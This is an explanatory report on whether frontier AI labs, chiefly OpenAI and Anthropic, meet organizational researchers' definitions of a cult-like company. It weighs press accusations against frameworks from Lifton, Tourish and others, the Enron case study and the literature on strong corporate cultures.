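# Do frontier AI labs meet organizational researchers' definitions of a cult-like company?

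## Who calls AI labs cults, and what are they claiming?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Since about 2020, reporters, investors, government officials and some industry insiders have compared the culture of these companies, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, to that of a religion or a cult.

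The comparison depends on three ideas that are more common inside the labs than outside them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. All four labs are trying to build it, and Fortune (2025) calls it the "holy grail" of the field. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future, and many people at the labs think AGI is one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2022 memo that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of AGI destroying or permanently stunting humanity. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. *Inside Anthropic's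 culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) explains that its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to the movement.

### Where the labs came from

DeepMind is the oldest of the four. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders and a promise that AGI would benefit everyone. According to StationLM's podcast summary *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?*, distrust of Hassabis was part of the motive. Karen Hao, the reporter who has written the most about life inside OpenAI, told Big Think that Musk and Altman disliked Google's dominance of AI and wanted to dominate it themselves.

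Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left and founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. An earlier Fortune profile dates the company to 2020 and Nolan to 2021, probably because the group left in December 2020 and set up the company afterwards. Musk, who had also broken with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. So at least two of the four labs, and arguably three, exist partly because their founders did not trust an earlier lab with AGI, and people who start a company for that reason tend to think it matters a great deal who wins.

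None of these companies is still a small group of believers. Olson reported in a February 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, that Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees and OpenAI twice as many. OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 during the year, according to MokaHR, a hiring-software vendor and not an ideal source. DeepMind is a division of Google, which Olson said had 183,000 employees. By the time Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees according to Nolan, and 5,300 according to d’Ancona (2026) in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*.

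If those figures are right, well over half of Anthropic's staff joined after Olson's column appeared. Descriptions of its culture in 2022, or even in 2025, therefore date from before most of its current employees joined.

### The accusers and their sources

OpenAI was the first AI lab to be described in religious terms. In February 2020, Hao profiled the company in MIT Technology Review, and TNW's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarized the profile that week. Hao called the company's charter, its published statement of purpose, "sacred", and wrote that Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture". A forum thread, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?*, quotes her account of spending three days in the office and conducting close to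 three dozen interviews with staff, former staff, collaborators, friends and specialists elsewhere in the field. Many of those who had worked there insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation.

*Inside the chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), written when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, draws on ten interviews with current and former staff. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at the company or were close to it, by Big Think's count. OpenAI did not help with the book, and its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at headquarters, according to The Nation's review (2025). The word "cultish" in the Big Think interview is the interviewer's. Hao answered that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission and that OpenAI took it "to a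 different level", with a quasi-religious sense of purpose that Altman seeks to cultivate. Hao's is the best-sourced reporting on any lab's culture, but she is a committed critic whose book likens OpenAI to a colonial empire, so her factual reporting deserves more trust than her choice of metaphor.

By 2026 the label had mostly moved to Anthropic. Stephanie Palazzolo's "The Cult of Anthropic", in the technology news site The Information, describes the company's workforce as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer and reports that some researchers call it "cultish". She does not name those researchers or say whether they work at Anthropic. Her most detailed evidence is about hiring and comes from people who interviewed there, including an engineer who relayed what a recruiter had said. Job candidates see little of how a company treats people after hiring them.

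Olson's column is more favorable to Anthropic than its title suggests. She argues that devotion to safety makes the company unusually productive, because employees who agree on the mission waste less time on internal friction. Bloomberg lists the column as *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (2026); "cult of safety" appears in the syndicated version. Olson attributes the description "cult-like atmosphere" to unnamed people close to the company. The one insider she names, the engineer Boris Cherny, told her only that he and his colleagues are there to make AI safe, and employees of almost any company with a mission might say they are there to serve it.

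The Information returned to the theme in the summer of 2026 with Weinberg's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. A Chinese translation of the feature, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), includes an unnamed investor's remark that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The investor could see the company's finances and perhaps its briefings, but not its daily life. Other investors in the feature complain that Amodei ignores their advice, and an investor with that complaint might well call him "religious".

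The Washington Post's November 2026 report, which Slashdot excerpts at length, has the strongest sourcing of the Anthropic stories. The Post spoke to over a dozen people who know the company's culture, including several current and former employees. It also reviewed a screenshot of a text in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the company's culture interview, which tests fit with its values, was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was plainly half joking, and people make the same joke about fraternities, gyms and startups. The message is good evidence that some employees know how Anthropic looks from outside, but weaker evidence that this impression is accurate.

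In a long essay published within a week of the stock listing, D'Ancona writes that the "collective presumption" of Anthropic's staff has led them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places". The essay opens with public events (the listing, the founders' pledges to give away most of their shares, and a quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of Claude), and no inside informant appears there. His larger complaint there is about recklessness, because he thinks people convinced of their own virtue have acquired enormous power. That could be true even of a company whose employees are entirely free to argue and to leave.

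Government officials have used similar language with less evidence. According to StationLM's summary, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, called Anthropic part of a "Doomer cult". D'Ancona recounts that during Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, an undersecretary of defense wrote that Amodei had a "God-complex", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called him an "ideological lunatic". These are insults from opponents in a policy fight, and none of them describes how Anthropic treats its employees.

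Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) is the weakest of these sources. Its headline states the worship as fact, but its summary calls the reports unverified. The article deserves no weight unless a witness supports its claim.

Signed accounts from insiders are rare. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov, a former junior employee, describes the period from October 2022 to May 2023. He reconstructs conversations from memory, says that emotionally intense moments are over-represented, and warns readers not to treat the account as showing "what Anthropic is like". He also kept to the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. His account is narrow, but readers can tell who is speaking and when he was there, which they can't do with most of the press coverage.

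No one in these accounts calls Google DeepMind or xAI a cult. Their cultures may be more ordinary, or reporters may have investigated them less. Whether a company has been called a cult is weak evidence of whether it is one, so a fair test has to apply the same criteria to all four companies.

### Beliefs, devotion and control

The people quoted above use "cult" to make different accusations. Some mean that lab employees believe strange things, some that the employees are unusually devoted, and a few that the company controls them. Because the same word is used for all three claims, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

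Several accounts describe strange beliefs about AI. In an extract from Hao's book on Slashdot, an OpenAI researcher says that some colleagues expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". The Nation's review mentions two company retreats at which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligent AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "faith-based" and unscientific. Amodei, however, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and asks for sober analysis instead. His warning proves little, since the head of a cult-like company would also have good reason to give it.

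The oddness of a lab's beliefs is a poor test of whether it is a cult, because how odd a belief seems changes with events. The belief that AI would soon be dangerous sounded far stranger in 2020 than it did in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model from public release, saying it might find and exploit unpatched flaws in browsers and operating systems. Belief in AI catastrophe also doesn't depend on a lab's influence. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Nolan reports that one of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September over safety. Coxon left because of the same fear that led to Anthropic's founding.

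The evidence for unusual devotion is decent, at least at Anthropic. Palazzolo, Olson and the Post all report it from different informants. Olson writes that when Meta was spending heavily to recruit senior researchers in 2025, its leaders tried to attract Anthropic's people by assuring them that Meta would move away from releasing its models openly, a practice Anthropic staff thought dangerous. Recruiters rarely need to promise a change in company policy. But devotion also has ordinary causes. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, compared Anthropic in Olson's column to armies that fight better when they think the cause is noble. Money also gives employees a reason to stay, and d'Ancona estimates that the average Anthropic employee held $59 million on paper at the opening share price. Devotion may also be fading. Nolan's informants, three former employees and two others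 familiar with the company, say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

People usually condemn cults for controlling their members by manipulating them, cutting them off from other views, punishing doubt and making it ruinous to leave. Intense belief alone doesn't draw the same objection, because adults can believe in a coming rapture, or give their twenties to a cause, without anyone having wronged them. A company could do all of these things to employees who believe nothing in particular, or none of them even if it is full of intense believers.

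Press coverage is thinnest on control, and Hao comes closest to alleging it. She told Big Think that OpenAI has an ability to "put blinkers on its employees", who live in echo chambers where everyone they speak to talks in the same fervent terms. Her 2020 profile also reported that OpenAI tied pay to how well employees adhered to the charter. The Post's sources at Anthropic asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation, much as Hao's sources at OpenAI had. Each of these facts fits an ordinary secretive company as well as a controlling one, since echo chambers form without anybody designing them, many employers reward conformity to stated values, and staff who talk to reporters without permission usually fear for their jobs.

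Devotion and control may be hard to separate, because a company that shapes its employees' beliefs well enough doesn't need threats. The evidence on whether AI labs shape beliefs this way is mixed. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so they arrived with their convictions, and the company selected for those convictions. But Hao, who has followed some OpenAI employees for years, says their beliefs shifted dramatically after they joined. Neither observation shows whether employees could voice doubts at work, or what they would have lost by quitting.

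Those questions are about conduct, which leaves evidence in contracts, court filings, resignations and the treatment of dissenters. Organizational researchers have published definitions of cult-like companies that list this kind of conduct, so the charge can be tested for each lab.

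## How do organizational researchers define a cult-like company?

Most published definitions of a cult-like company go back to research on political indoctrination in the 1950s. American researchers wanted to know how Chinese Communists had got prisoners and citizens to adopt beliefs they had previously rejected. Management scholars later borrowed the findings to describe employers. Researchers disagree about which features matter, and there is no agreed test.

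### Thought reform

Later authors draw repeatedly on a list by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) set out eight features of "thought reform", the Chinese government's program for remaking people's beliefs. He based them on the experiences of fifteen Chinese citizens and twenty-five Westerners who had been through the program. He offered the features as criteria for judging any environment and called the condition they add up to "ideological totalism".

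The workplace illustrations in this table are invented, and most are much milder than anything Lifton described.

| Lifton's feature | What it means | Workplace illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and say, and eventually what they admit to themselves | Managers read private messages and tell staff to ignore the press |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders engineer behavior so that it looks spontaneous, and justify this by a higher purpose | Organizers script the "unplanned" testimonials at a company meeting |
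| Demand for purity | Members divide the world, and themselves, into good and evil | Colleagues treat someone who took the job partly for the money as corrupt |
| Cult of confession | Members must expose private thoughts and faults, including faults they don't have | Teams meet weekly to admit lapses in commitment |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the basic doctrine, and leaders claim scientific certainty for it | A manager takes doubts about the company's forecasts as proof of ignorance |
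| Loading the language | Stock phrases end discussion of hard problems | A worry about overwork gets the reply "that isn't mission-aligned" |
| Doctrine over person | When experience conflicts with doctrine, members must distrust the experience | An exhausted employee hears that true believers don't burn out |
| Dispensing of existence | Only people who accept the doctrine have a right to exist, literally or figuratively | Staff cut off a friend who joins a competitor |

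Lifton considered milieu control, the control of communication within a group, the most basic of his eight criteria for thought reform because the others depend on it. People who regularly hear other views can compare the group's doctrine with them. He also thought that no group ever controls communication completely.

Lifton described two ways people respond to manipulation. Those who trust the group may welcome it. Those who have lost that trust but see no way out learn to read the cues, comply, and help manipulate others, a state he called "the psychology of the pawn". The two responses can look the same from outside, so visitors who report that a company's employees seem enthusiastic can't easily tell whether they are believers, pawns or people who simply like their jobs.

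Lifton set no threshold for totalism. The more clearly an environment shows the eight features, the more closely it resembles totalism, but he warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading" because many fairly moderate environments show some of them. Loaded language, for example, exists to some degree in every group, so a lab's in-house jargon is almost no evidence of totalism, while a ban on outside contact would be strong evidence. He also thought totalism tends to come and go, so a description of a company in one tense month may not fit it a year later.

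One of Lifton's concessions is especially relevant to intense workplaces. He thought environments that come very close to totalism but keep alternative paths open could offer people unusual intellectual and emotional depth. He thought even a fully totalist environment could enlarge the life of a person who had the chance to leave it and the inner strength to make use of the experience.

Lifton writes that where totalism exists, even a scientific organization becomes "little more than an exclusive cult", in a passage that Apologetics Index, a website about religious movements, reproduces from the book. He later used the term more narrowly, for groups that combine thought reform, a leader whom members increasingly worship, and economic, sexual or other exploitation of members.

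### The inspiring leader

Lifton mainly studied a state program, but Dennis Tourish, a British scholar of leadership, and Ashly Pinnington applied his work and other research on cults to companies. In *Transformational Leadership, Corporate Cultism, and the Spirituality Paradigm* (2002), they criticized transformational leadership, a popular theory of management, arguing that this style of leadership pushes companies toward "corporate cultism." Tourish uses that term for companies whose leadership and culture work like those of cults.

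The political scientist James MacGregor Burns introduced the idea of transformational leadership in 1978 by contrasting it with transactional leadership. A transactional leader exchanges pay for work, and each side keeps its own goals. A transformational leader changes what followers want, so that they adopt the organization's goals as their own. Burns assumed the new goals would serve everyone's interests. Tourish and Pinnington saw no reason to assume this, since a leader who can change people's goals can also do so for his own benefit. Scholars of business ethics call this "the Hitler problem", because it is hard to say why Hitler would not count as a transformational leader under Burns's description.

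Business schools and management writers had mostly praised the style for two decades. In the manuscript of the article, Tourish and Pinnington cite an observation that business students regularly hear senior executives give talks billed as "the view from the top" but rarely hear from entry-level employees.

They broke the theory into five parts and listed the form that each part takes in a cult:

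- Charismatic leadership. Followers see the leader in a semi-divine light and as the only source of key ideas. Power collects in the leader's hands, along with privileges that nobody else has.
- A compelling vision. It is "totalistic", meaning that it claims authority over everything. People must agree with it in order to belong, it travels only from the top down, and those who dissent from it pay a penalty.
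- Intellectual stimulation. Management writers usually mean by this that a leader gets people to think afresh. In a cult, the thinking serves the vision, which members regard as a key to secrets that outsiders can't understand. It takes over their time, thoughts and energy.
- Individual consideration. Leaders persuade members that the vision meets their deepest needs and that the leader cares personally about their welfare. Former members and researchers call the early, flattering stage "love bombing". The attention rewards compliance and stops when a member dissents.
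- A common culture. Members copy each other's speech, dress and gestures, and believe that the group can't succeed unless everyone shares the culture. Those who depart from it lose social rewards they value.

Penalties for dissent appear under three of the five headings, and the article's argument is mainly about dissent. Tourish and Pinnington describe a loop in which junior people who want influence exaggerate their agreement with the boss, who takes it as sincere and becomes more confident. The leader gets the credit when a decision goes well, while everyone blames outside conditions when it goes badly. Either way, the company concludes that it needs more of the same leadership.

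This account is plausible, but the article compares two bodies of writing and does not study any particular company. The two also match more closely in their headings than in their details. A chief executive could have charisma, a vision, clever staff, a habit of mentoring and a company culture, and still leave critics alone. She would match all five headings and perhaps none of the signs listed under them. The detailed signs are therefore a better test of an AI lab than the headings.

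Tourish and Pinnington place organizations on a continuum, and they say that transformational leadership no more turns a company into the Moonies than one episode of drunkenness makes someone an alcoholic. They use a 1986 definition of "cult" from the American Family Foundation, an organization that studied cults. It describes a group that shows great or excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing, and uses unethical manipulation or coercion to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community. Devotion alone does not meet this definition, though almost any demanding employer could meet the "possible detriment" condition.

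### Devotion to the job

Two years earlier, Arnott (2000) had offered a looser definition in *Corporate cults*, with a chapter on each of three marks: devotion, charismatic leadership and separation from community. Dave Arnott taught management at Dallas Baptist University and was concerned about people whose jobs had taken over their lives. A library catalogue's summary of the book describes employees who promise unconditional obedience to their leaders, give up vacation days, and put time and energy into the company at the expense of family and community.

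Tourish (2000), in *Book Review - Corporate Cults*, strongly criticized Arnott's book, complaining that it based its definition of a cult mostly on a reading of the Eagles song "Hotel California". His more serious objection was that Arnott treated child care, gyms, health plans and evenings out with colleagues as lures into the company's belief system. Tourish argued that this standard would make most organizations cults, so the word would explain nothing. He added that real cult leaders are rarely so generous, and asked where the gym facilities had been in Jonestown, the Guyana settlement where members of the Peoples Temple died in a mass suicide and murder in 1978.

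Tourish was right that Arnott's criteria would classify too many companies as cults. His Jonestown argument is weaker, because a company can both spoil and control its employees. He later concluded that Enron, which spoiled its employees, strongly resembled a cult.

Unlike the other authors, Arnott also offered a test that employees could fill in, the Work Relationship Survey. Its 20 items cover devotion, leaders' charisma and separation from the community, and he adapted them from three well-validated questionnaires. But he gave no validation data for the combined version and did not justify how he interpreted the scores. A high score at an AI lab would be hard to interpret without scores from hospitals, law firms and ordinary software companies. Tourish was scornful, but he thought the survey and its sources might help other researchers.

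Arnott's concern with family and community reappears in INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the business school INSEAD, which warns about firms where work becomes more important than both. It also warns about charismatic leaders, swift punishment of dissenters and an "us vs. them" attitude toward the outside world.

### How pressure becomes belief

None of these lists explains how an ordinary employee comes to sincerely hold the company's beliefs. *Manufacturing Conformity* (Tourish, Collinson and Barker, 2009) proposes a mechanism called coercive persuasion, in which people adopt the organization's norms as their own and stop noticing the pressure that led them to do so. The paper distinguishes this from coercive power, which only forces compliance, for example by threatening to fire employees who come to work late.

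Tourish and colleagues took the mechanism from the psychologist Edgar Schein's 1961 study of American prisoners of war in the Korean War. The prisoners' Chinese captors had persuaded many of them to adopt Communist beliefs, which some kept for a time after their release. Schein identified nine techniques, and Tourish and colleagues found a workplace counterpart for each.

The process starts with anxiety. The captors gave prisoners no release date, and frightened people look for a group to join. In companies, reorganizations and staff turnover can have a similar effect. The newcomer then meets people who have already adapted and benefited from it, whether fellow prisoners further along in the program or mentors and senior colleagues in a company. Shared rewards give the group a reason to press the newcomer to conform. The captors rewarded a group only if every member accepted the new point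 of view, and some companies reward staff by team.

Meanwhile, leaders repeat the doctrine until it seems self-evident. Prisoners wrote confessions and criticized themselves, and any problem with the doctrine was treated as a fault in the prisoner. Tourish and colleagues see a parallel in performance appraisals that look for failings in individuals but not in the company. Leaders reward conformity and withdraw rewards from people who dissent. The captors also withheld news that might remind prisoners of their old attachments, and kept them short of sleep. The corporate versions are monitored email, residential courses that discourage contact with families, and long hours, such as the weeks of 70 hours or more that Tourish and colleagues report at General Electric, Microsoft and Enron. Converts support anyone who gives in, so agreement brings relief.

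Pretending to agree with a company's ideology is a poor defense against it. Tourish and colleagues cite the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that performers can be taken in by their own act, and research suggesting that people's private views drift toward what they say in public. An employee who recites the values at every meeting just to be left alone may come to believe them. The company then hardly needs to watch her, because she checks her own conduct against the ideology.

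Their corporate examples don't always fit the theory. They quote an email in which Neal Patterson, chief executive of the health-software company Cerner, complained that the parking lot was nearly empty at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and told managers to call meetings in the evening and on Saturday mornings. The email is an ordinary threat from a boss, and it wouldn't lead anyone to adopt Cerner's values sincerely.

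A bigger problem is that almost every large employer has mentors, teams, appraisals, bonuses and a mission statement. In Korea the techniques worked on people who could not leave, and Schein's explanation of their conversion started from that physical restraint. Tourish and colleagues acknowledge that companies are not prison camps, that mentoring may be entirely harmless where nobody is imposing an ideology, and that employees resist even under close surveillance, as studies of call centers have found. They also note Schein's finding that the techniques worked only on some people, depending partly on their predisposition and prior interest in the ideology. Employees at AI labs may have had that prior interest. But if they already held the beliefs when they joined, as many of Anthropic's early staff did, the company did not need coercive persuasion to produce them.

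### Enron as a test case

Researchers have applied these ideas in most detail to Enron, an energy company once valued at $70 billion on the stock market. It went bankrupt in 2001 after its leaders had hidden debts and misreported earnings. In 2005, Tourish and Naheed Vatcha compared Enron's internal culture with the features that Tourish and Pinnington had listed, treating vision and intellectual stimulation as a single feature.

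They worked from published material, mainly a book by Brian Cruver, a former Enron employee, and one by the journalist Mimi Swartz and Sherron Watkins, the executive who became the company's best-known whistleblower. They also used press reports and academic studies.

Enron put candidates through a grueling recruitment process. After a first interview, they went to a "Super Saturday" in Houston, where eight people interviewed them in succession for 50 minutes each, with one ten-minute break. Tourish and Vatcha connect this with a 1959 experiment in which people valued a group more after a harsh initiation. Once hired, employees heard from managers that they were the brightest and best in the world, and bonuses were so large that luxury-car dealers brought cars to the office at bonus time. In exchange, employees worked up to 80 hours a week. Tourish and Vatcha liken the combination of ordeal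 and flattery to a religious conversion. One of their own sources compares the intensity to that of a top law firm, which seems at least as apt.

Twice a year a Performance Review Committee graded every employee from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, in a system staff called "rank and yank". The bottom 15 percent had until the next review to improve, but improving enough was almost impossible because the committee always had to find another 15 percent. Most of these employees soon left. Those in the middle groups knew they could be next, so they had a reason to rate colleagues badly, and they made deals with one another to protect their own grades. Because the grades were subjective, managers could use them to reward loyalty and get rid of critics.

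Enron employees who raised doubts fared badly. A 1995 survey found that many staff were uncomfortable saying what they thought, and a former senior manager described an unwritten rule of "no bad news". People who questioned the accounts could expect a transfer or a smaller bonus at best. When Watkins took her concerns about the accounting to Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, he asked the company's lawyers within days whether there were grounds to fire her. Meanwhile, Enron's leaders gave staff and investors false information and promoted a long ethics code whose headings included respect and integrity.

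Tourish and Vatcha concluded that Enron's culture strongly resembled that of many well-known cults, except where money was concerned. Cult members usually give up their possessions, while Enron paid its employees well, although most of them lost their retirement savings in the collapse. Tourish and Vatcha also said that Enron was too complex for a single explanation.

Their case is strongest on the treatment of dissent, where they describe what specific people did. Other parts are weaker. For example, they compare Enron traders' identical blue shirts, which Cruver noticed when he arrived in a green one, with the uniform dress of the Hare Krishnas, but traders at many companies dress alike.

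The choice of sources weakens the whole study. People who write books about a company after its disgrace know the outcome and tend to remember the warning signs. They also have reputations to protect. Watkins is the heroine of the events she helped to describe, and an employee who went along with a fraud looks better if the company had a hold over its staff. Employees who found Enron an ordinary, well-paid workplace had less reason to write a book and less chance of selling one. Tourish and Vatcha point out that Cruver's and Watkins's accounts agree closely, but both appeared in 2003, after two years of news coverage that both authors could have read. The researchers acknowledged that such accounts are not objective truth and that they interpreted them using a framework chosen in advance.

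Some of the evidence predates Enron's collapse, including the 1995 survey. In June 2000, when the company was still admired, The Economist suggested it could be seen as "some sort of evangelical cult". But Harvard Business School faculty wrote eleven case studies praising Enron, so hindsight was not the only source of error.

Tourish and Vatcha also had no comparison company. They picked Enron because it had failed spectacularly and then looked for cult-like features in it. To learn whether harsh interviews, forced rankings and 80-hour weeks distinguish cult-like companies from others, they would have needed to look just as closely at similar companies that did not fail. The same problem will arise with any AI lab that suffers a scandal, since former employees will then reinterpret what happened there.

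*Exploring the distinctions between a high performance culture and a cult* (Spector and Lane, 2007) draws five characteristics from the literature on cults: persuasion, isolation, elitism, charismatic and dogmatic leadership, and wealth that does not benefit the members. Spector and Lane found that all five applied to Enron, whereas Tourish and Vatcha had treated pay as the one feature that did not fit. Both pairs of researchers used published sources. Whether Enron's employees benefited from its wealth probably depends on whether one values their shares before or after the crash. Anyone assessing AI labs faces the same choice, because many of their employees are rich mainly in shares.

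### Where the definitions agree

This report compares AI labs on five markers, which cover most of what these researchers describe. A marker is an observable feature that a published definition treats as a sign of a cult-like organization.

Mission totalism means treating the mission as beyond question and judging every other commitment by it. Founder reverence means exceptional deference to the organization's leaders. The research covers leaders in general, but at AI labs they are often founders. Secrecy means withholding information from members or the public. Social enclosure means drawing members' time, friendships and information inside the organization. Punished dissent means that people who disagree lose pay, status, friends or their jobs.

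In the table, "yes" means the author makes the marker a main feature of the definition or case study. "Partly" means the marker appears in a weaker form or under another heading.

| Source | Mission totalism | Founder reverence | Secrecy | Social enclosure | Punished dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifton | Yes | Partly: reverence for those who originate the doctrine | Partly: control of communication | Yes | Yes |
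| Arnott | Partly: devotion to the job | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tourish and Pinnington | Yes | Yes | Partly: an example of unethical persuasion | Partly: the vision takes over members' time | Yes |
| Tourish and Vatcha, on Enron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: long hours | Yes |
| Spector and Lane | Partly: persuasion and elitism | Yes | Partly: lack of transparency | Yes | Partly: lack of dialogue |
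| Tourish and colleagues | Yes | Partly: leaders set the ideology | Partly: managers control communication | Yes | Yes |

All six definitions include mission totalism, founder reverence and social enclosure in some form, though none of the three is a main feature in every one. All but Arnott's three marks also include punished dissent. Secrecy is the least essential marker and is prominent only in Tourish and Vatcha's study, where the leaders were concealing a fraud. Lifton thought that totalist leaders need not hide their control of communication because they consider it justified. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make an AI lab especially cult-like.

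The agreement across the six rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because Tourish wrote or co-wrote three of the sources, and he and his co-authors drew on Lifton. Tourish's emphasis on dissent partly explains the strong agreement in the dissent column. Still, Lifton reached the same conclusion about dissent from interviews about Chinese thought reform, long before anyone applied it to workplaces.

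None of the six lists how hard it is to leave as a separate feature, but several of the arguments depend on it. Schein's prisoners could not leave. Lifton thought even a totalist environment might do a person some good if they could leave. An employee who can resign, keep her friends and shares, and speak freely about the company afterward is in a very different position from one who can't, even if both work under the same mission statement and chief executive.

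## Where does a strong culture end and a cult-like one begin?

Several management researchers have noticed that cults and successful companies win people's commitment in some of the same ways, and some recommended those techniques to managers. If they are right, a company can look like a cult in many respects without harming its employees.

### Culture as a means of control

In *Corporations, Culture, and Commitment* (1989), the management scholar Charles O'Reilly compared cults, religious organizations and companies with strong cultures. A company has a strong culture when its people widely share its norms and hold them intensely. O'Reilly treated culture as a way of controlling people and traced commitment to four techniques: step-by-step commitment, symbolic management, consistent cues from colleagues, and rewards beyond money.

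The four can work together, as in the case of a hypothetical engineer who gives up a weekend for a test project, takes a pay cut to join, and then volunteers for a difficult launch. Because each step is small and freely chosen, she explains it to herself by deciding that she believes in the company. Her managers give the work a meaning, perhaps by describing a week of dull debugging as a contribution to curing a disease. Her colleagues all seem to care about the same things, so she starts to care about them too. The company also rewards her with recognition and approval, which it could withdraw without cutting her pay.

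O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman developed the argument in a 1996 chapter, *Culture as Social Control*, which argues that cults and strong-culture companies rely on the same ordinary psychology, and that people under social control can feel free while conforming more than they would under formal rules. *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (2003), by Chatman and Sandra Cha, describes norms as shared standards for judging whether behavior is appropriate. Rules need a manager to enforce them, but colleagues enforce norms themselves, with anything from embarrassment to exclusion from the group.

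According to *Separating Religion from Cult*, a student paper (Wheeler, 2020), O'Reilly also suggested telling a cult from a strong culture by the type of commitment members show. Members of cults and religious organizations internalize the group's values, or adopt them as their own. Employees in a strong culture identify with the company because it "stands for something they value".

The distinction between internalizing a value and identifying with a company that holds it doesn't work well for AI labs. Outsiders can't observe which of the two an employee is doing. Many good nurses have also internalized the values of nursing, and hospitals do nothing wrong by hiring them. By this criterion, an AI safety researcher's concern about AI would be a sign that Anthropic is cult-like, even if she had that concern before she applied.

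### Admired companies with "cult-like" cultures

Jim Collins and Jerry Porras used "cult-like" as a compliment in *Built to Last* (1994), a bestseller that reported their six-year study of 18 "visionary" companies, including Disney, IBM, Nordstrom, 3M and Procter & Gamble. They chose the companies from a survey of chief executives and paired each with a rival that had started with similar prospects but done less well, such as Norton for 3M and Zenith for Motorola.

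*Building Companies to Last* (Collins, 1995) compares 18 visionary companies with rivals and reports that in 17 of the 18 pairs, the visionary company was guided more by a core ideology, meaning core values and a purpose beyond making money. Collins and Porras chose the word "ideology" because they had found "an almost religious fervor" in the visionary companies that was weaker in their rivals. *Should Company Culture Be Like a Cult* (Yohn, 2019), a consultant's article that draws on Collins and Porras's book, lists three other resemblances to cults: indoctrination of new staff, elitism, and fervent belief in the ideology.

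Some of Collins's examples would sound sinister in an exposé. Disney calls its employees "cast members" and its customers "guests", and it requires every newcomer to take a course called Disney Traditions, which teaches that the company's business is to make people happy. At Granite Rock, a rock-and-asphalt company in California, anyone who doesn't accept the ideology doesn't belong, however much business they might bring in. Top salespeople at Manco, which sells duct tape, yell the company cheer and jump into an ice-cold pond.

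Collins's companies differ from Tourish's picture of corporate cultism in two ways. Collins thought a great company should outlast any charismatic leader, and he blamed egocentric bosses for several of their rivals' failures. He also wanted companies to keep their core ideology fixed and experiment with everything else. 3M let staff spend 15 percent of their time trying out ideas, and David Packard gave people at Hewlett-Packard "immense operating freedom" within clear objectives. An employee could therefore believe fervently in the company's purpose and still disagree with the boss about most of the work.

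Phil Rosenzweig, a management professor in Lausanne, attacked *Built to Last* and similar books in *The Halo Effect* (2007). According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he objected that the researchers selected winners, and nobody can learn what causes success by studying only successful companies. He also objected that the success didn't last. Of 17 visionary companies he checked, only eight beat the S&P 500 in the five years after the study period ended in 1990, about what chance would predict. Walton Insights' *Were These Books Built to Last?*, a review from the University of Arkansas, is more favorable and finds that almost all 18 visionary companies still met the book's original criteria, which include being old and widely admired.

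Collins and Porras did study less successful rivals, so the complaint that they selected winners is not quite fair. Rosenzweig's main objection is more damaging. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions*, he argues that observers infer a company's culture from its financial results. Journalists praised Cisco's strategy and customer focus in the late 1990s, then condemned both when its share price collapsed, although the company had barely changed. This bias affects interviews, press articles and case studies, so people may have described the winners as fervent because they were successful, and comparing them with matched rivals doesn't correct for that.

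Rosenzweig's criticism weakens the claim that cult-like cultures make companies succeed. It does much less to weaken the evidence that these practices exist, since Disney's vocabulary and orientation course don't depend on what people think of its share price. But the same bias can distort accounts of AI labs, both when the labs are doing well and after a scandal.

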